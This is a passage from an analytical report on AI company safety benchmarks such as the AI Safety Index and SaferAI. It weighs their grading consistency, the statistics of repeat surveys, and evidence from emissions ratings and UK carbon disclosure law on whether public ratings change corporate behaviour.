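Even a large drop could come from a change in the measure, though. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition of the Index with 33 indicators, and the latest has 37. A reader could remove new criteria from SaferAI's scores and recalculate the total, but this is impossible with the Index because it has grades only for whole domains.

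The Institute could instead ask the current panel to grade a few evidence sheets from the previous edition, without saying which edition they came from. If the panel gave xAI's Winter 2025 evidence a D again, the company's fall in grade would look real. If it gave that evidence an F, the panel or the grading standard would have become harsher.

### Keeping a tracker up to date

AI Lab Watch, the scorecard that ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta, was last updated in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect Anthropic's rewrite or anything else companies have done since. Old scores remain useful as history, but readers can easily mistake them for current ones. An index that draws on an inactive tracker, as the Future of Life Institute's did, has to find later evidence elsewhere.

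A yearly review would have caught only one of Anthropic's five versions from 2026. It would be more practical to watch for revisions and rescore a framework whenever its text changes, and to run a full review of every company once a year. For SaferAI, rescoring one revised framework would take 65 checks instead of the 780 in a full review. Each company's entry should show the version scored and the date someone last looked for a newer one. If the project loses its funding or staff, the page should carry a notice at the top that updates have stopped.

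### What a second round must hold constant

The MIT review of 200 large companies is so far a single baseline, so it can't show whether companies are acknowledging more risks than before. To find out whether those companies have changed, the team would have to review the same 200 again, even if some have shrunk. It would need a new sample to find out whether today's largest companies say more about AI risks than the largest companies of 2025 did.

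Returning to the same companies also gives a more precise answer. Suppose 65 of the 100 randomly chosen companies acknowledged no risk in the first round and 55 acknowledge none in the second. Behind this fall of ten percentage points, 15 companies have started to acknowledge a risk and five have stopped. The standard error of the change is:

√(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

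The 95% margin is about 8.5 points, so the fall is larger than chance would readily explain. With two separate random samples of 100, the standard error would be:

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

The margin would then be 13.5 points, and the same fall could easily be luck.

Coding errors are a bigger problem when reviewers look for change. If reviewers wrongly code a random 5% of companies in each round, about 9.5% (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 19 of the 200 companies, will seem to have changed even if none has. The team should therefore check every apparent change against the documents from both rounds before reporting it.

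| What to hold constant | If that is impossible |
|---|---|
| The companies | Report results for those in both rounds, and list mergers and departures |
| The types of document and the searches | Report results for the document types covered in both rounds |
| The search terms | Run the new list on the old documents too |
| The language model and its instructions | Recode the old passages with the new model |
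| The rule for what counts | Recode the first round under the new rule |
| The time allowed for companies to reply | Compare the results before any replies |

The language model will probably be the hardest part of the method to keep the same. OpenAI may have retired GPT-5.2 by the second round, and a better model might find acknowledgements that the old one missed. Companies would then seem to have become more open when only the model had improved. A second team could measure that effect by running the new model on the first round's passages before looking at any new documents.

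## Whether public benchmarks change what companies do

Suppose a second round of the MIT review finds that twice as many companies acknowledge AI risks. The first round may have prompted some of them, but new laws, a series of incidents or imitation of competitors could produce the same increase. To claim that the review had an effect, the reviewers would need evidence for each step between publishing a result and a change in a company's conduct.

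| Step | Evidence for AI benchmarks so far |
|---|---|
| People notice the result | Plenty of press coverage |
| Someone the company depends on reacts | Thin and mostly indirect |
| The company changes a policy or publishes more | Some, mostly of publishing more |
| Staff act differently | Almost none |

Public benchmarks attract press attention, but there is much less evidence that they put pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute lists Reuters, NBC News and the LA Times among the outlets that have featured its AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators, but it is hard to find an engineer who refused a job, or a customer who switched supplier, because of an AI company's grade. When the index's December 2025 grades came out, six of the eight companies did not immediately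 reply to a request for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

### Polluters with bad ratings

Research on pollution is more informative, because emissions can be measured. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that investors use to choose socially responsible companies. They expected a poor rating to have the most effect on firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

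Firms with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none, according to the Chicago Booth Review (2015). A summary of *How firms respond to being rated* reports that companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve. No law required companies to act on the ratings, but the ratings may have worked partly because companies in those industries already had regulators to worry about.

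The comparison with unrated firms is important because a firm that gets a poor rating after an unusually dirty year will probably improve the next year anyway, so its own before-and-after figures would overstate the rating's effect. But the comparison could understate the effect. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* argues that unrated firms may respond when their peers receive ratings, which would narrow the gap between rated and unrated firms.

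A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies rated as generous later gave less. The researchers suspect that managers worried about seeming careless with shareholders' money and did not want the extra scrutiny. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise firms with favourable ratings, although slowly. An AI developer with a reputation for caution might have similar worries.

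### A legal duty to report emissions

In 2013 the UK began requiring its listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with just over 100 listed in other EU countries, using emissions data from 2009 to 2018.

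The study estimated that the law cut the UK companies' emissions by about 8%. It used a method called difference-in-differences, in which any change at the UK companies beyond the change at the others is counted as the law's effect. For example, if average emissions fell from 100 to 95 at the other companies and from 100 to 87.4 at the UK ones, the estimated effect would be a cut of 8%, because 87.4 ÷ 95 = 0.92. The UK companies' gross profit margins did not change significantly.

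The size of the cut is uncertain. The published company-level results imply a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 12%, but Downar and colleagues had estimated 14–18% in a 2020 version of the paper. All the companies subject to the law were from the UK, so anything else that affected UK industry at the time could look like an effect of the law. The researchers left out power producers because the UK raised their carbon costs in the same year, but they could not rule out an effect from the law's other environmental reporting duties.

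The law revealed very little new information. An EU register already showed the emissions of every industrial site in the study, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies took part in a voluntary reporting scheme, the Carbon Disclosure Project. The law added a single emissions total for each company, in a report that its board had to approve and its auditor had to review. Directors who were reckless about compliance could be fined.

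Downar and colleagues also describe a study by Grewal of companies that were already reporting voluntarily. Those subject to the UK law later reported larger cuts than those that weren't. This is the best evidence here that a legal duty adds something to voluntary disclosure. It doesn't show whether companies responded to the fines, to the board's involvement or to the prominent display of one embarrassing number, which is the only one of the three that a benchmark can supply.

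The cut may also overstate the real reduction, because the law covered a company's own emissions and those from the energy it bought, but not those of its suppliers. In a working paper, *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, Deng, Hung and Wang (2024) compared 321 UK companies with 522 others. The emissions that the UK companies had to report fell, but their estimated supply-chain emissions rose by 4.3% relative to the comparison group, and their total hardly changed.

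A small percentage rise can cancel a larger percentage cut if the rise applies to a bigger number. If a company emits 100 tonnes itself and 200 through its suppliers, reducing its own emissions by 8% cuts 8 tonnes, but a 4.3% rise in its suppliers' emissions adds 8.6 tonnes.

Supply-chain figures are mostly a data provider's estimates, and an earlier study of the same law found no such rise. But Deng and colleagues also checked the suppliers' own emissions, which are easier to measure. These rose at the UK companies' foreign suppliers and fell at their British ones, which also had to report. One would expect this pattern if companies had moved their dirtier work abroad.

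### How far the climate precedent goes

Saeri and colleagues use the 8% cut to argue that mandatory disclosure can change behaviour. In their account, climate reporting was voluntary and patchy at first. Researchers then measured it systematically, a task force published a common framework in 2017, and governments later made reporting compulsory. They place AI at the start of the same process.

The 2017 framework can't have caused the cut, because the UK law came four years earlier. In 2013 companies already had an accepted way to count emissions in tonnes, but there is no equivalent unit for misalignment or loss of privacy.

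Downar and colleagues draw on a survey of earlier research to list conditions that make a reporting duty likely to change conduct. These include precise standards, enforcement, information that matters to the business, and managers who are able and motivated to improve the reported figure. A law could require companies to acknowledge AI risks and fine those that didn't. But a company can improve its record of acknowledgements by adding a sentence to its annual report, while improving its emissions figure requires emitting less or moving the emissions elsewhere.

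The precedent therefore supports compulsory reporting of things outsiders can count and check, such as serious incidents or the share of attacks that get past a filter. It gives much weaker support for compulsory statements about risk.

### What AI companies changed

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that the industry had begun to take the AI Safety Index more seriously, and he cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. Google's description of the policy in the Institute's survey helps reviewers, but it doesn't show that Google's employees are better protected than before. Google also had another reason to review its policy, because California had passed SB 53 that year, which requires an anonymous reporting channel.

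Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so benchmarks deserve little credit for the frameworks that followed. SaferAI did influence G42's framework, but it did so by helping to write it rather than by benchmarking the company.

There is stronger evidence that the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed what companies do, because its 2024 edition led participating companies to disclose new information. But this effect was on disclosure rather than other practices, and half as many companies agreed to submit reports for the next edition.

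Scores in the AI Safety Index give a mixed picture. Seven companies appear in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

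Six of the seven scores rose, but the indicators changed between editions. The grades can also be unstable. DeepSeek got an F in Summer 2025, a D that winter and an F again the following summer. Its conduct could have changed that much in a year, but a change in the evidence or the grading seems at least as likely an explanation.

xAI is the clearest case of a company becoming less cooperative. It was among the four American companies that answered the survey in late 2025, when Meta was the only one that didn't, but in 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not. Its lower score partly reflects this. Mistral never replied, although Tegmark said the Institute had contacted it "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company can ignore a voluntary survey indefinitely if it is willing to accept an F.

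While the Index was grading them, leading companies also weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge in February 2026, yet its score was slightly higher that summer than a year earlier. The Index's reviewers criticised the change, and the score might have risen more without it, but a penalty that isn't visible in the overall grade is unlikely to deter a company.

These changes fit Chatterji and Toffel's expectation that companies respond where improving is cheap. Answering questions about a whistleblowing policy takes a few days of staff time, while a developer that keeps a promise to stop training could lose its position in the market. Benchmarks will probably affect the first kind of measure more than the second.

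A better test would need a comparison group, which is nearly impossible for frontier developers because there are so few and most already receive grades. It is feasible for large companies in general. Reviewers could assess 400 companies, send a random 200 their results, and publish no company-level results until the second round. If 45% of the companies that received their results then acknowledged an AI risk, compared with 35% of the others, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.6. That is just large enough to detect an effect on acknowledgement, but the public would have to wait for the results.

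### How a benchmark can make things worse

The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index came with advice to each company on improving its practices and its scores, according to Cumming, and SaferAI suggests an improvement for every criterion. This advice helps a company that wants to do better, but a company could also copy the suggestions into its framework to raise its score and change nothing else.

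Keeping the rubric secret would prevent companies from writing policies just to match it, but then nobody could learn from it or check the scores. A better remedy is to give at most half marks for written policies and the rest for evidence that the practice is running, such as the dates and results of safety drills. Much of this evidence is confidential, however, so a careful company may get only half marks, the same as a careless one. Small developers may also lack the staff to prepare the evidence.

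SB 53 fines companies that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. SaferAI's rubric does little to offset this. Its criterion on halting development is worth 3.25 points, so a company that softened its wording and fell from 50% to 10% on that criterion would lose only 1.3 points from its total. The company's lawyers would probably accept that loss to avoid a possible $1 million fine.

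Reviewers could publish the share of testable commitments next to the total. A framework with 30 commitments, of which an outsider could test six, would be "20% testable". Companies might respond by adding trivial testable promises, such as reviewing the document every March. Reviewers would then have to judge which commitments matter, and they would sometimes disagree. Lawmakers could address the incentive more directly by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, but those requirements might soon become outdated.

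Benchmarks can also penalise the companies that disclose most. Saeri and colleagues point out that companies get little credit for disclosing AI risks and may attract criticism, because so few others do it. For example, suppose an index deducts 10 points for every serious incident it learns about, and hidden incidents have a 25% chance of coming out. A company would then lose 10 points by admitting an incident, but only 2.5 on average by hiding it.

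The index could instead deduct 5 points for an incident the company reports itself and 20 for one that somebody else exposes. With a 25% chance of exposure, a company that hid an incident would then lose 5 points on average, the same as if it had reported it. However, a company that reported serious harm would lose only 5 points, and the method fails when exposure is unlikely. With a 5% chance of exposure, the deduction for an exposed incident would have to be 100 points.

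The UK emissions law also suggests that companies may move a risk to where nobody measures it. For example, a developer graded on its public releases could keep its most dangerous model for internal use. Reviewers can widen the benchmark to cover internal use and suppliers, but evidence about these is harder to get. The UK government considered including supply-chain emissions but decided against it because of the cost to businesses. Only 20% of the institutions that responded to its consultation had supported the idea, according to Deng and colleagues.

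### A standard list of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues propose that large companies report on AI risks in three tiers. They borrow from climate reporting, where the requirements also vary with a company's sector and its place in the supply chain.

| Tier | Who reports | Example for a bank that deploys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | All large companies | AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| Sector | Companies in sectors that experts consider vulnerable to the risk | AI-enabled fraud |
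| Role | Companies whose role makes them responsible for the risk | Risks from several AI systems interacting |

The researchers want companies to also state which risk each of their measures addresses. This would make the list more useful than a set of standard warnings.

Companies might first object to the amount of work. For the 100 largest companies, the experts considered the sector "extremely vulnerable" in 813 of the 2,300 pairs of company and risk. If the second tier covered only those pairs, the average company would have to report on about eight risks, compared with the 2.9 it acknowledges now. Describing these risks would take a few pages at most. Matching each one to a control would take longer, because legal, security and product teams would have to agree on the matches.

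A bank could also complain of duplication, since US-listed companies already have to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. Regulators could let it answer the core question in that disclosure, provided it says what AI changes.

Confidentiality is a weaker objection to naming a risk than to describing the controls for it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive details confidentially to regulators. In most countries, large companies other than frontier developers have no confidential reporting channel designed for AI. The researchers want these reports to supplement public disclosure, because investors and outside reviewers need public information to compare companies.

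The hardest objection to answer is that the tiers are too crude. Ninety-six of the 100 largest companies are deployers, so a risk assigned to deployers in the third tier would in practice become part of the common core. The experts gave deployers a high level of responsibility for multi-agent risks, but a retailer with one customer-service chatbot may have no AI systems that interact with each other.

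Regulators could let companies explain why a risk on their list doesn't apply. Some companies would use the same stock sentence for every risk they wanted to avoid, and somebody would have to read the explanations and challenge the poor ones. But an outsider can check a statement like "we run one chatbot, and it has no contact with other AI systems", and a reviewer learns far more from it than if the company had said nothing.
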